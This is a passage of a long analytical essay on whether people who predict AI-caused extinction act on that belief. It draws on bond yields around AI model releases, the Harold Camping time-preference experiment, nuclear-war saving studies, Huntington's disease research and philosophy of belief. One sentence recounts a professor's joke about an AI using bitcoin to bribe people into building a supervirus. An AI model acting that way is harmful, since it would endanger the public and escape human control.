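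Lermen's objection limits whom the 35 per cent figure applies to. A pessimist with $100 in savings at 2 per cent can spend it today and give up $129 in 2030 if humanity survives, whereas spending Caplan's $100 would mean repaying $200. Their savings are the cheaper source however high their credence in extinction. The bet is a good deal only for people who have run out of savings and cannot borrow elsewhere for less than 5.5 per cent, and few well-known pessimists are in that position. Turning down such a bet is therefore weak evidence that someone does not expect extinction.

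The bet is also an imperfect test of the optimist's beliefs. If everyone dies, Caplan will have no use for the $100 he gave up, and if he is alive, Yudkowsky owes him a return of 5.5 per cent. Unless Caplan would have spent the money before 2030, he should like those terms even if he privately agreed with Yudkowsky about AI.

### Do long-term interest rates show a fear of extinction?

If many investors felt as Soares does, interest rates should rise. These investors would save less and try to borrow more, so companies and governments would have to offer higher rates to attract the remaining savings. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish develop this argument across several standard families of economic model in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). They also apply it to expectations of explosive growth, which they define as world economic growth above 30 per cent a year, because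 people who expect to be far richer soon also have less reason to save.

If η is 1 and ρ is 1 per cent, a rise in expected growth from 2 to 30 per cent would raise the real interest rate from 3 to 31 per cent. Chow and colleagues noted in their original post that real rates in their data had never gone above 5 per cent. At the end of 2022, investors were lending to the American government for 30 years at 1.6 per cent after inflation.

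The evidence linking real interest rates to growth is stronger than the evidence linking them to the risk of death. In the countries with long records of inflation-linked bonds, higher real rates have tended to come before faster growth. No comparable data exist for extinction, so Chow and colleagues rely mostly on studies of individuals whose life expectancy changed, such as people in Malawi who saved more after AIDS treatment reached them. They also cite a few papers that found that Americans who feared nuclear war saved less. Neither kind of study shows what happens to interest rates when a whole society becomes more afraid.

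Rates have since risen a good deal. In August 2026 the US Treasury sold 30-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.973 per cent, the highest in nearly 25 years, according to TipsWatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). (A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it to the end.) EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) puts the ten-year real yield at 2.91 per cent on 2 December.

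Basil Halperin, one of the three economists, does not think this means that investors have adopted the views about AI common in San Francisco. In March 2026, when the 30-year rate was 2.75 per cent, he said in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that the rate was still within historical norms and far below what it would be if investors expected 30 per cent growth. He cautioned that growth of 5 per cent a year would be astounding but hard to detect in interest rates.

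If every investor had a credence of 0.9 in extinction within ten years, the ten-year real rate should be far above 20 per cent, and it isn't. A credence of 0.2 would add only about 2.3 percentage points. To detect that, an economist would have to know what the rate would be if nobody feared extinction, which is hard to estimate when the 30-year real rate rose from below zero to 1.6 per cent in 2022 alone. Even if fear of extinction had caused the whole rise in the 30-year rate between the end of 2022 and August 2026, which is implausible, the implied risk would be about 1.4 per cent a year, or 13 per cent over ten years. So today's rates are good evidence that the market as a whole does not share the views of the professor at Bloom's festival, but they don't show whether investors put the chance at 10 per cent or have never considered it.

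The rise has more ordinary explanations. Robertson (2026), in the Reuters analysis *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, connects it with heavy borrowing by governments and AI companies. A company that borrows to build data centres pushes rates up whether or not anyone fears AI. The economist Robin Brooks blames government deficits. He notes in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026) that long-term yields hardly moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November 2026. He argues that yields should have dropped if AI borrowing had been holding them up.

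*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) tested such explanations more formally. It studied the natural rate of interest, which is the real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. By many estimates this rate has risen by about one percentage point since 2020, which the paper calls a puzzle. Christensen and Rudebusch took four daily estimates of the rate drawn from bond prices and added up their changes in three-day windows around each kind of news. Fiscal news accounted for about a fifth of the rise. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points around AI news.

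Chow and colleagues suggested betting on higher interest rates, and someone who did so from the end of 2022 would have made money. By August 2026, a bond that makes a single inflation-linked payment after 30 years had lost about a quarter of its real value, and a short seller would have gained roughly that much before costs. If deficits caused the rise in rates, though, the bet succeeded for a reason unrelated to AI. Mowshowitz distrusts the trade because, like buying puts, it makes money only if investors realise what is happening early enough for the winner to enjoy the profit.

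### Why bond yields fell when new AI models came out

Andrews and Farboodi look at changes in rates, so they don't need to know what the rate would otherwise be. In the July 2026 version of their paper, they take 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, and track US government bond yields from six weeks before each release to six weeks after. Under the Ramsey rule, long-term yields should have risen if investors had concluded from each release that explosive growth or extinction was closer. They fell instead, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later.

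Bond yields move for many reasons. The ten-year real yield rose by nearly 0.3 points in ten days in November 2026, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) records. With 30 dates, a pattern could easily be luck, so Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and measured how often yields moved as much around those. After allowing for the number of bonds they had tested, the result was significant at the 5 per cent level in the three weeks before and after a release, but not over six weeks on either side.

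They also sorted the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. After 17 releases, the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier, and yields fell significantly around those releases. After the other 13, the forecast moved later, and yields did not change significantly.

In the simplest model, lower yields mean that investors expected slower growth or saw less chance of an extreme outcome, by which Andrews and Farboodi mean either a disaster such as extinction or a world so abundant that money no longer matters. If extreme outcomes alone explained the average fall in yields, each release would have had to lower investors' annual probability of such an outcome by 0.098 percentage points. Over 30 releases that adds up to about 2.9 points, so investors would have had to start in late 2022 with an annual probability of at least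 2.9 per cent, or about 26 per cent over ten years. That is hard to reconcile with their lending for 30 years at 1.6 per cent. They would also have had to become less worried about extinction each time AI improved faster than expected.

Andrews and Farboodi have a more direct test. A change in the chance of extinction alone cannot alter the relative price of two payments due on the same date, so they compared ordinary government bonds with inflation-linked ones of the same maturity. Around the releases, the ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to the linked ones at long maturities. Something else must therefore have changed in investors' minds, perhaps their expectations of inflation. The test does not rule out that their fear of extinction changed too.

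Several economists have proposed explanations in which yields fall even though investors expect AI to succeed. In a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. The gains go to people who own risky assets. Everyone else worries about losing their wages to AI and wants safe savings, so they accept a very low return. In a related account by Ricardo Caballero, AI makes rich households richer, and because they save a larger share of their income, they have more to lend, which lowers yields.

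A third explanation is that faster growth would help the American government pay its debts, which would make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of this, since the price of insurance against an American default hardly moved around the releases. Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, challenges the Ramsey rule. If AI leads to much better things to buy, such as cures that are unavailable today, a dollar might be worth more in the future, and people would want to save for those things. His argument weakens the inference from low rates to slow AI progress, but not the inference about extinction, since nobody would be alive to buy the cures.

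The paper's history shows how hard these results are to interpret. The abstract of an earlier version by Andrews and Farboodi, which covered AI releases in 2023 and 2024, already reported falling yields. When Marginal Revolution posted it in September 2025 under the paper's title, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, the blog answered "No". The 2026 version also reports falling yields and concludes that investors may well take the possibility seriously, because AI releases move the price of bonds that have no direct connection with AI.

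Neither research programme can isolate what investors believe about extinction. The level of interest rates reflects impatience, fear of extinction and hope of growth together, and in Chow and colleagues' own theory the fear and the hope both raise it. The changes that Andrews and Farboodi measure could come from any of these, or from worries about jobs, inflation or government debt. Bond prices also depend most on the people with the most money to lend, so the yield on a 30-year Treasury bond would not noticeably change if every AI safety researcher stopped saving.

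## How people behave when they expect death or the end of the world

Critics who conclude that people do not believe in an AI catastrophe because they have not hedged against it assume that anyone who sincerely expects a disaster changes what they do with their money. This assumption cannot be tested on people who worry about AI, because their sincerity is what is in dispute. Better evidence comes from people whose beliefs are easier to establish, such as the followers of a preacher who named the day of the Rapture, Americans during the Cold War, and families with a fatal inherited disease. How much these people changed their behaviour depended largely on how sure they were and how soon they expected the end.

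### The $500 that Harold Camping's followers refused

Harold Camping, who ran the American Christian network Family Radio, announced that the Rapture would happen on 21 May 2011. He said God would take the saved to heaven, and everyone else would suffer on a ruined Earth until its destruction that October. Either way, money would be useless after 21 May. Family Radio spent tens of millions of dollars advertising the date, and journalists reported that some followers were spending down their savings or closing their businesses.

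In *The Economics of Faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) tested whether Camping's followers believed his prediction. On the two Sundays before the predicted date, they set up a table outside his Bible study in Alameda, California, and offered people a choice between $5 that day and up to $500 in four weeks. Each person saw a picture of 50 balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500, and circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 that day. The researchers tossed coins to decide whether the choice would count. If it did, they drew a ball from a bag. If the person had circled the amount on that ball, they received a cheque for it dated four weeks ahead; otherwise they received a $5 cheque dated that day. Nobody could gain by exaggerating, because the circles affected which payment a person got but not the size of either payment.

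The researchers made the same offer to Seventh-day Adventists at a church in San Francisco. Adventists also expect Christ to return soon. Their church grew out of a movement that wrongly predicted Judgment Day would come in the 1840s, and Adventists now believe that nobody can know the date.

Of Camping's 23 followers, 22 preferred $5 at once to any later payment of up to $500, and the other would have waited for $200. The 29 Adventists behaved like people in ordinary experiments on patience, and the median Adventist was willing to wait for $7.

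To turn these answers into credences, suppose that a follower is as patient as the median Adventist and has a credence of p that the world will end on the date. The later payment is useful only if it does not, so the smallest amount worth waiting for is

$7 ÷ (1 − p)

That comes to $14 for a credence of 0.5 and $70 for 0.9. It passes $500 at about 0.986, so Augenblick and colleagues concluded that the typical follower was at least 98.6 per cent sure. Most followers had also claimed to be certain in a questionnaire.

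Unlike a short position, the experiment offered believers money before they expected the world to end. A sincere believer would take $5 right away and give up a later payment they expected to be useless to them. Someone only pretending to believe would have to give up as much as $500 to keep up the pretence.

*The demand for religious beliefs and the economics of faith* (2016), a post on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, concluded that groups that expect the end of the world "really mean it", at least in an experiment. The post therefore accepted a choice about money as evidence of that belief, although none of these believers had made a bet that would pay when the world ended.

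### How far the experiment can be trusted

The experiment was small, and about half the people who read the consent form declined to take part. Some refused because the draw looked like gambling or because they would not work on the Sabbath. Augenblick and colleagues thought these people were probably the stricter believers, so their absence is unlikely to have exaggerated the result.

A bigger concern is that the stakes were small. Someone who circled every amount above $5 would have won $79 on average if the draw took place, so a refusal cost about $74. But for some participants the draw took place only if a coin landed heads four times in a row, which cut the expected cost to less than $5. A person might pay that much to avoid feeling disloyal. For the others, the draw depended on a single coin toss, so the expected cost was about $37. They refused just as often, which suggests that the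 followers were not simply making a cheap gesture. Ethics rules prevented the researchers from offering sums like $5,000.

People made their choices in private, though a researcher asked anyone who had circled nothing to confirm that they wanted the $5. Distrust of the researchers probably doesn't explain the choices either, since the Adventists had the same reasons to doubt that a cheque would clear and were happy to wait.

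Refusing to wait for the $500 suggests even more certainty than the formula implies. As in the bet between Caplan and Yudkowsky, savings were a cheaper source of money to spend. A follower with $5 to spare could have spent it that week and still waited for the $500. Refusing therefore made sense only if followers were practically certain or about to spend their last dollar. For the same reason, the method can miss weaker beliefs. A person with savings and a credence of 0.5 could sensibly wait for $10 and look no more worried than an Adventist.

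How soon people expect the end matters at least as much as how likely they think it is. On average, the Adventists put the chance of Judgment Day within their lifetimes at about 40 per cent, higher than the chance of extinction given by many people who worry about AI. They still had no reason to hurry, because 40 per cent spread evenly over 40 years is only about a one in a thousand chance in any particular four weeks. That would add less than a cent to the $7.

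Someone worried about AI who puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 20 per cent would ask for about $7.01. The professor at Bloom's festival, who puts it at 99 per cent, would ask for only $7.25 if he thought the risk was the same every month. So someone can sincerely expect the end of the world and still make ordinary decisions about money over the next month.

Augenblick and colleagues also suggest that the followers had in a sense chosen their belief. Camping's evidence was a reading of scripture that most Christian authorities rejected, and the followers believed that only those with full faith would be saved. If so, people can hold a belief because it meets a need and still be sincere enough to lose money by acting on it. Even if AI worriers cling to the dramatic fear because it holds their group together, as Cowen speculates, that would not show that they are pretending.

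Believing a forecast sincerely does not make it more accurate. When the predicted hour passed, members of an online forum for believers decided that Camping must have meant midnight in Jerusalem. When that passed too, someone pointed out that they had forgotten daylight saving time.

### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

During the Cold War, far more people feared a catastrophe, and with better evidence, but they had no date for it. The economist Joel Slemrod suspected that Americans saved less when they were more afraid. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, Slemrod (1986) took a standard statistical model of the American saving rate since the Second World War and added measures of how threatening the world seemed. One was the setting of the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* uses to show how close it thinks humanity is to destroying itself.

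A national saving rate also responds to taxes, interest rates, share prices and the age of the population, and a few decades of data are not enough to separate all these effects from the effect of fear. For example, Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, cite Gallup polls in which the share of Americans who saw at least an even chance of world war within ten years fell from 52 per cent at the end of 1983 to 29 per cent in 1989. Slemrod's theory implies that saving should have risen, but by official estimates American households' saving fell from roughly a tenth of their disposable income in 1983 to about 8 per cent in 1989. Fear may still have reduced saving, but if so, other factors must have lowered saving by more than the decline in fear raised it.

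Comparing individuals avoids part of this problem, because everyone in a survey faces the same interest rates and news. Russett and Slemrod found in telephone surveys from April and October 1990 that people who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving and more likely to be drawing down their savings. The pattern held after allowing for many demographic, economic and psychological differences.

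Fear may not have caused the difference, though. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986), a review of more than 50 studies, reports that people who were anxious about nuclear war also tended to feel vulnerable, have low self-esteem and little support from others, and use drugs. Any of these could make it harder to save. Fiske notes that nobody knew whether the anxiety caused the other troubles or resulted from them. People may also use the threat of nuclear war as an excuse. One study in the review describes "hedonists", who thought the prospect of nuclear war justified enjoying themselves now. They rated war as very likely but reported only moderate worry, as one would expect if some of them had wanted to spend the money anyway.

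To show that fear causes people to save less, an economist would need something that changed their fear and nothing else about them. Russett and Slemrod had only a survey, so they could control only for the differences they could measure. There has been little sustained research since then. Kause et al. (2026) mapped the studies of what people believe, feel and do about nuclear weapons, and found renewed interest but mostly scattered, one-off studies.

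### Why most people did nothing about the bomb

Fiske found that people held bleak beliefs about nuclear war but rarely acted on them. On average, people surveyed in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three, and people in Chicago put it at one in two. By 1983 about 70 per cent of Americans rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor. Fiske estimates that the typical person's answers implied a one in three chance of dying in a nuclear attack. Yet most people rarely thought about nuclear war, and hardly any wrote to a politician, joined a group or signed a petition.

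Fiske argues that this was not necessarily irrational, because most people believed that nothing they did would affect whether a war happened. That is a good defence of not protesting, but it doesn't apply to saving, since people can save less even if they have no hope of preventing a war.

The low annual risk justifies the savers' behaviour better than their helplessness does. A one in three chance of death spread over 45 years is about 0.9 per cent a year, which is a reason to save only slightly less. The behaviour of the 52 per cent in the Gallup poll is harder to justify. If they thought there was at least an even chance of world war within ten years and did not expect to survive it, many of them should have stopped saving, as Clara should at a credence of 0.5. Household saving would then have collapsed, and it didn't. Either people gave the pollsters higher numbers than they believed,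 or they believed the numbers and did not act on them. Critics of people who worry about AI must choose between the same two explanations, which in 1983 applied to tens of millions of ordinary people who had no reputation or company to promote.

The few who did act chose actions that suited their beliefs about survival. Antinuclear activists tended to think that people could prevent a nuclear war but not survive one, so they campaigned. Survivalists thought the reverse, so they built shelters and stored food. The activists thought about nuclear war far more than most people did, so a lack of shelters or supplies among them was not a sign of indifference. Many people who worry about AI also think that a catastrophe could be prevented but not survived, and some of them work full time on preventing it.

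How often people think about a danger also affects what they do about it. In November 1983, American television showed *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the Midwest. Viewers became more pessimistic about shelters, food and their own chances of survival, and some called antinuclear groups for information. But people did not change their minds about arms policy or send Congress large numbers of letters, and within several weeks they thought about nuclear war no more than they had before.

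### People who know they may die early

Genetics provides better evidence about cause and effect than surveys of fear do. Huntington's disease usually appears between the ages of 30 and 50, gradually damages movement, thinking and mood, and kills about 20 years later. A child of someone with the disease has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation, and everyone who inherits it eventually becomes ill. Since 1993, a blood test has shown for certain whether someone carries it. Because children inherit the mutation at random, carriers and non-carriers from these families should be alike in most other ways.

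*Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) compared people who had started with the same risk of Huntington's disease and found that those with the mutation completed less education and job training. The elasticity of college attendance with respect to life expectancy was about 1.0, so a 10 per cent shorter life expectancy was associated with about 10 per cent less college attendance.

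As a rough illustration, suppose an 18-year-old who would otherwise expect to live 60 more years thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of extinction within ten years. The student then expects to live about 49 more years on average, or 18 per cent fewer. If the same elasticity applied, 82 of every 100 such students who would have gone to college would still go. A critic therefore could not conclude that a student was insincere about the risk just because the student went to college.

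Even that may overstate the change, because the student is uncertain. In *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey studied 1,001 people at risk of Huntington's who had not been tested when they joined a research project that began in 1999. Participants regularly said how likely they thought they were to carry the mutation, and doctors separately judged whether they were showing signs of it. After allowing for age and similar differences, people who were sure they carried the mutation were more than twice as likely to have retired as people who were sure they did not. People who were unsure retired at the same rate as those who were sure they did not carry it, and so did people whose symptoms implied at least a 90 per cent chance that they did.

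Part of this could be sensible, because retirement is hard to reverse and someone with an even chance of being healthy has good reason to keep working. That reason is much weaker for someone with a 90 per cent chance of having the mutation. Some of the people who were sure they had it may have retired because they were already too ill to work. But illness alone would also have raised retirement among people who had clear symptoms and were still uncertain.

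Oster and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which people partly choose what to believe. Someone who thinks they are healthy enjoys the years before the illness more, but suffers later from having made the wrong plans. If the added enjoyment outweighs that harm, they choose the optimistic belief and plan accordingly. Among untested people in whom doctors saw unmistakable signs of Huntington's, the average estimate of their own risk was only 52 per cent, and 11 per cent said there was no chance at all. Fewer than one in ten participants took the test during the study. *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease* discusses how the disease itself can make people less aware of their symptoms, so wishful thinking may not be the whole explanation.

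The model does not fit AI worriers neatly, because people who wanted to protect their peace of mind would presumably give low estimates of the danger, and the worriers give high ones. But the retirement figures show that people can report a substantial risk of early death and still plan as though it were zero.

Some people who know they will become ill buy a hedge that pays out while they can still use it. Huntington's patients need years of nursing, and long-term care insurance covers such costs. *Genetic Adverse Selection* (Oster, Shoulson and colleagues, 2009) reports that carriers of the Huntington's mutation are up to five times as likely as the general population to own this insurance. Few Americans have it, so most carriers may still be uninsured even at five times the usual rate.

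Some dying people have also found a way to benefit from a hedge that would otherwise have paid out only after their death. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, thousands of Americans with AIDS sold their life insurance to investors for part of its face value. The patients got cash to spend while they were alive, and the investors collected the insurance when the patients died. The same trade would not work for extinction, because no investor would be left to collect.

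### Risks that people accept and still do not cover

Few Californians doubt that the state will have more large earthquakes. Government scientists estimate a 72 per cent chance of at least one of magnitude 6.7 or more in the San Francisco Bay area between 2014 and 2043. Ordinary home insurance does not cover earthquake damage. Insurers must offer that cover as an extra, but only about one in ten Californian homeowners has it.

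Many of the other nine have reasons unrelated to disbelief. The insurance is expensive, and the owner usually has to pay for a large part of any damage first. A policy with a 15 per cent deductible on a house insured for $600,000 pays nothing towards the first $90,000 of damage. Some owners also expect the government to help after a disaster. People who worry about AI but think put options cost too much are making a similar judgement about price.

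Everybody knows that they will die, yet polls usually find that at least half of American adults have no will. Cost is a poor excuse, since a simple will can cost less than a year's earthquake insurance. Without a will, the law decides who inherits, which suits some families. Others, such as unmarried couples, could leave a partner with nothing. Someone in that position who keeps putting off a will is failing to prepare for an event they are certain of, even though they care about the people it would hurt.

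These examples count against the view that any missing precaution proves disbelief. But they offer only a limited defense of people who expect an AI catastrophe, because most people rarely think about their own deaths. Someone who works on AI risk every day and writes about it in public cannot easily explain a missing precaution as forgetfulness.

### How large a change to expect

| Group | How sure they were | When they expected it | Who would die or suffer | What they did |
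| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camping's followers | Almost certain | Within two weeks, on a named day | Everyone | 22 of 23 refused up to $500 |
| Americans who feared nuclear war | Often between one in three and one in two | No date | Most people | Saved somewhat less, though fear may not be the cause |
| People sure they carry the Huntington's mutation | Certain | Over decades | Themselves | More than twice as likely to retire |
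| People unsure whether they carry it | Anywhere in between | Over decades | Themselves | Retired no more often than people sure they were healthy |
| Californian homeowners | Expect more large earthquakes | No date | Their region | About nine in ten have no earthquake insurance |

People changed their behaviour dramatically when they were almost certain of the outcome and it was days away. When they were certain but had decades left, researchers could detect the change across a group but could not use it to identify a particular person. When people were unsure and had no date, the change was small or absent. Most people who worry about AI are in this last position. In Clara's case, a credence of 0.2 implied cutting her saving by about a third, but the Huntington's results suggest that many real people in her place would not change their saving at all.

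Expecting extinction should change people's behavior more than expecting an early death. A parent with Huntington's still has a reason to save, because the children may outlive them by decades, while someone who expects everyone to die has no heirs to save for. But a positive blood test is conclusive, whereas someone worried about AI knows that many well-informed people think the danger is small. They may give their own estimate when asked and still plan around something closer to the average opinion.

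Bloom's professor is nearly as sure as Camping's followers were, but he expects the end within about ten years, while they expected it within two weeks. He is most like people who know they carry the Huntington's mutation. They retire at more than twice the usual rate, but even at that rate most of them could still be working. One professor with a pension could therefore be one of those who never changed their plans. But if a hundred people who shared his forecast all saved for retirement exactly as their colleagues did, they would be behaving unlike any group in the table that was equally sure of an early death.

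## What a missing hedge says about sincerity

People who are sure that something terrible is coming often carry on much as before, so a critic who sees a worried person living normally still has to work out why. Philosophers who hoped to define belief in terms of behaviour faced a similar problem in the 1950s.

In 1949 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in many ways. His example was a gardener who expects rain and so leaves the watering can in the shed, keeps a coat handy and plants out more seedlings. Peter Geach replied in 1957 that this assumes the gardener wants the garden to thrive, when he might be a discontented servant who hopes to ruin it. Geach also gave the example of Samuel Johnson, who did penance by standing bareheaded in the market place at Uttoxeter. If Johnson was waiting there for a threatened shower, he was acting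 on an expectation of rain, but nobody could have guessed it without knowing about the penance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler example, in which someone who likes getting wet leaves their umbrella at home however sure they are that it will rain.

How a person acts on a belief depends as much on their other beliefs as on what they want. In *Perceiving* (1957), Roderick Chisholm imagines a man called Jones who expects to meet his aunt at the railway station but goes to the bus terminal, mistaking it for the station. A stranger who saw him there would think he had no interest in trains. Similarly, a woman who buys Nvidia shares because she thinks they will protect her family from AI looks as if she isn't worried at all.

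It is just as unclear why a person hasn't bought put options. They may think extinction is unlikely. They may think it is likely but have no use for money if it happens, so they bet as if its probability were zero. They may expect share prices to hold up until the end, or think that puts cost too much.

The philosopher Ullin Place, in a chapter on Ryle, disagreed with those who thought Geach's point was fatal to Ryle's theory. Ohm's law lets us calculate the current in a wire from the voltage and resistance together, though neither is enough alone, and belief and desire might jointly predict behaviour in the same way. This defends Ryle, but it doesn't help the critics much. An electrician who finds no current in a wire cannot tell from that alone whether the battery is flat or the wire is broken. Similarly, a critic who finds no put options in someone's brokerage account cannot tell whether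 the belief or the desire is missing.

It is still reasonable to ask for evidence from conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* distinguishes the doctrine that mental states are just behavioural tendencies from the looser attitude that claims about someone's mind need some support in what the person does. Cowen and Caplan have to adopt only the looser attitude, but they also need to know what the worrier wants and what else the worrier believes.

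### Does someone who predicts doom and lives normally believe it?

Suppose Daniel says that AI will probably kill everyone within ten years. He argues for this well and would say the same whenever he was honestly questioned. He also pays into his pension and plans his daughter's career as though he had never heard of AI. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how to describe people like him.

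If belief is a disposition to act, as Ryle held, Daniel's pension is strong evidence that he doesn't believe AI is dangerous. The philosopher David Hunter takes this view furthest, arguing that people can have "alienated" beliefs, which they themselves judge to be false, much as a smoker can want a cigarette and disown the desire. Daniel would then believe that AI is safe while judging that it isn't. Cowen similarly suggests that worriers know deep down that things won't be so bad. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, objects that this account of belief leaves out too much of what believing involves. Daniel's arguments, inferences and answers to questions are also things he does, and they all fit the belief that AI is dangerous.

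Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler take the opposite view, that belief is whatever governs our thoughtful responses to evidence. Gendler calls the rest, such as habits and gut reactions, "alief". On this view, Daniel believes in doom, and only his aliefs don't yet reflect it. Schwitzgebel replies that habits also respond to evidence (people who start parking in a new place soon walk towards it without thinking) and that considered judgements often don't. Pensions are a more specific difficulty for the view, because choosing a contribution rate on a form is about as deliberate as behaviour gets, whereas trembling on a glass floor high in the air, one of Gendler's examples, is automatic. Marley-Payne's *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* also argues against the general view that people believe what they say even when their conduct conflicts with it.

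Schwitzgebel thinks such people are in between believing and not believing. His main example is Juliet, a philosophy professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, yet is more surprised by a good essay from a black student than from a white one. Whether to say she believes in equality depends on who is asking. We can say yes to someone who wants to know which side she would take in a debate, but no to a black student wondering whether to take her class. Similarly, a conference organiser can safely say that Daniel believes in doom, while his pension provider can safely assume that he doesn't.

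But the answer "kind of" is little help to a minister who wants to learn from Daniel how dangerous AI is. Schwitzgebel thinks a single degree of confidence is often inadequate, because people can fall short of full belief in many ways. The minister still needs a number, and mostly cares how Daniel assesses the evidence, which his pension may not reflect. In a later essay, *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, Schwitzgebel defends a behaviourally demanding idea of belief, partly because it encourages people to examine themselves. The value of self-examination gives Daniel a good reason to think about his pension, but it is a weaker reason for the minister to ignore him.

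Daniel's credence might also change with his surroundings. Rowbottom's *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift* defends this explanation of people who act against their sincere assertions. Daniel might have a credence of 0.6 on stage and 0.05 in the payroll office, and be honest in both places. Schwitzgebel asks what such a person believes while mowing the lawn and thinking about something else. If Daniel's credence does shift this way, anyone who wants to use his forecast has to decide which credence to trust.

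### Is fear of AI like a religious belief?

Critics sometimes compare worry about AI to a religion. Van Leeuwen (2014), in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, offers a way to make this precise. He argues that the word "belief" covers at least two attitudes, as "jade" covers two minerals. Factual beliefs guide choices in every setting, provide the background for other thinking, and tend to disappear when the evidence goes against them. Religious credences generally do none of this. People feel that they ought to hold them, elaborate on them freely, and defer to special authorities about them. Van Leeuwen cites research on the Vezo of Madagascar, who treat their dead ancestors as powerful when building tombs or interpreting dreams, but otherwise treat death as the end of a person. He also cites a study of people leaving cults, in which a conflict of values, such as discovering that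 the guru had behaved immorally, set off the final doubts in 71 per cent of cases.

If Daniel's fear of AI were like this, it would affect what he said at conferences and online but not what he did with his pension. That would fit Cowen's guess that the dramatic fear holds a social group together.

In *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs*, Levy argues against the distinction. He surveys evidence that beliefs about ordinary matters of fact also guide people in some settings and not others, and that supernatural beliefs often guide behaviour across many settings. In *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation*, Van Leeuwen rejects Levy's alternative explanation, which relies on how easily and intuitively an idea comes to mind. The behaviour of Harold Camping's followers does not settle the dispute. They refused the $500 outside a Bible study, where a religious credence should be active, but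 some had reportedly also spent their savings or closed their businesses.

Even if Van Leeuwen is right about religion, a belief that has no effect on a pension has only one of the marks he lists. A critic would also have to show that Daniel ignores contrary evidence. We also don't know how many worriers are like this. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Van Leeuwen's later book, *Religion as Make-Believe*, points out that he has no systematic evidence on how common make-believers are among the religious.

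The anthropologist Dan Sperber instead distinguishes intuitive beliefs from reflective ones. People form intuitive beliefs by perception and simple inference, and use them without thinking about them. They hold reflective beliefs because of some further thought, such as that an expert said so or that an argument seemed sound. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier adds that reflective beliefs often lead to little besides talk. In 2016, a rumour spread that a pizzeria in Washington was hiding a child-abuse ring. One man went there with a rifle to free the children, while other believers left one-star reviews.

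Fear of extinction from AI is reflective, since people come to it through long arguments and nobody has seen AI cause an extinction. But some reflective beliefs guide a great deal of action, as when a patient accepts chemotherapy on an oncologist's word. So calling Daniel's belief reflective makes his ordinary life less surprising but does not explain why this particular belief has no effect. Psychologists have not settled when a particular belief influences behaviour, and *Understanding Belief-Behavior Correspondence* (2025) argues that earlier theories do not account for this.

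### The professor who dodged the question

The professor Paul Bloom describes put the chance of extinction within about ten years at 99 per cent. He was an enthusiastic speaker, and he made the festival audience laugh by explaining how an AI could use bitcoin to bribe people into creating a supervirus. Bloom conceded that the man's savings were nobody else's business, but guessed that he dodged the question about them because he didn't want to admit that his views had no effect on how he lived.

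Bloom never found out whether the professor was saving. His avoiding the question is weak evidence, because a yes would have made him look inconsistent and a no might have made him look reckless with his children's future. Even a yes might have meant little unless his contributions were voluntary, since many American universities require their staff to contribute to a pension.

Saving is still a better test of sincerity than shorting for someone with a credence of 0.99, because the argument against buying puts is also an argument against paying into a pension. He needs no financial skill or broker to stop contributing. Most professors save and hardly anyone owns puts, so a professor who acted on his forecast would stand out by how little he saved.

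The test is less informative at lower credences. Clara, with a credence of 0.2, should still save about two-thirds of what she otherwise would. A reader quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter still saves for retirement, but less than a few years ago, and spends the difference. A critic who knew only that this reader was still saving for retirement would miss the change.

### Explanations and excuses

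People who live normally while predicting doom offer several reasons besides the financial ones, and Schwitzgebel gives a useful way to judge them. Someone who believes the ice is thin may fail to warn other skaters because the sun has blinded him, and this doesn't count against his belief. But anyone could defend any claim about belief by excusing every exception, so there must be limits. Schwitzgebel's rough rule is to reject an excuse that would leave us with no useful generalisation about how believers behave. If a reason really explains someone's behaviour, we should expect them to behave differently where it doesn't apply.

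Social conformity passes this test for some choices. Society provides a standard plan of university, career, house and pension, but no comparable plan for a decade that may be the last. People who depart from the standard plan can lose friends and their colleagues' trust, which explains why a worrier keeps a conventional job and buys a house. Conformity doesn't explain why the same person doesn't cut pension contributions or buy a few put options, since colleagues wouldn't see either choice.

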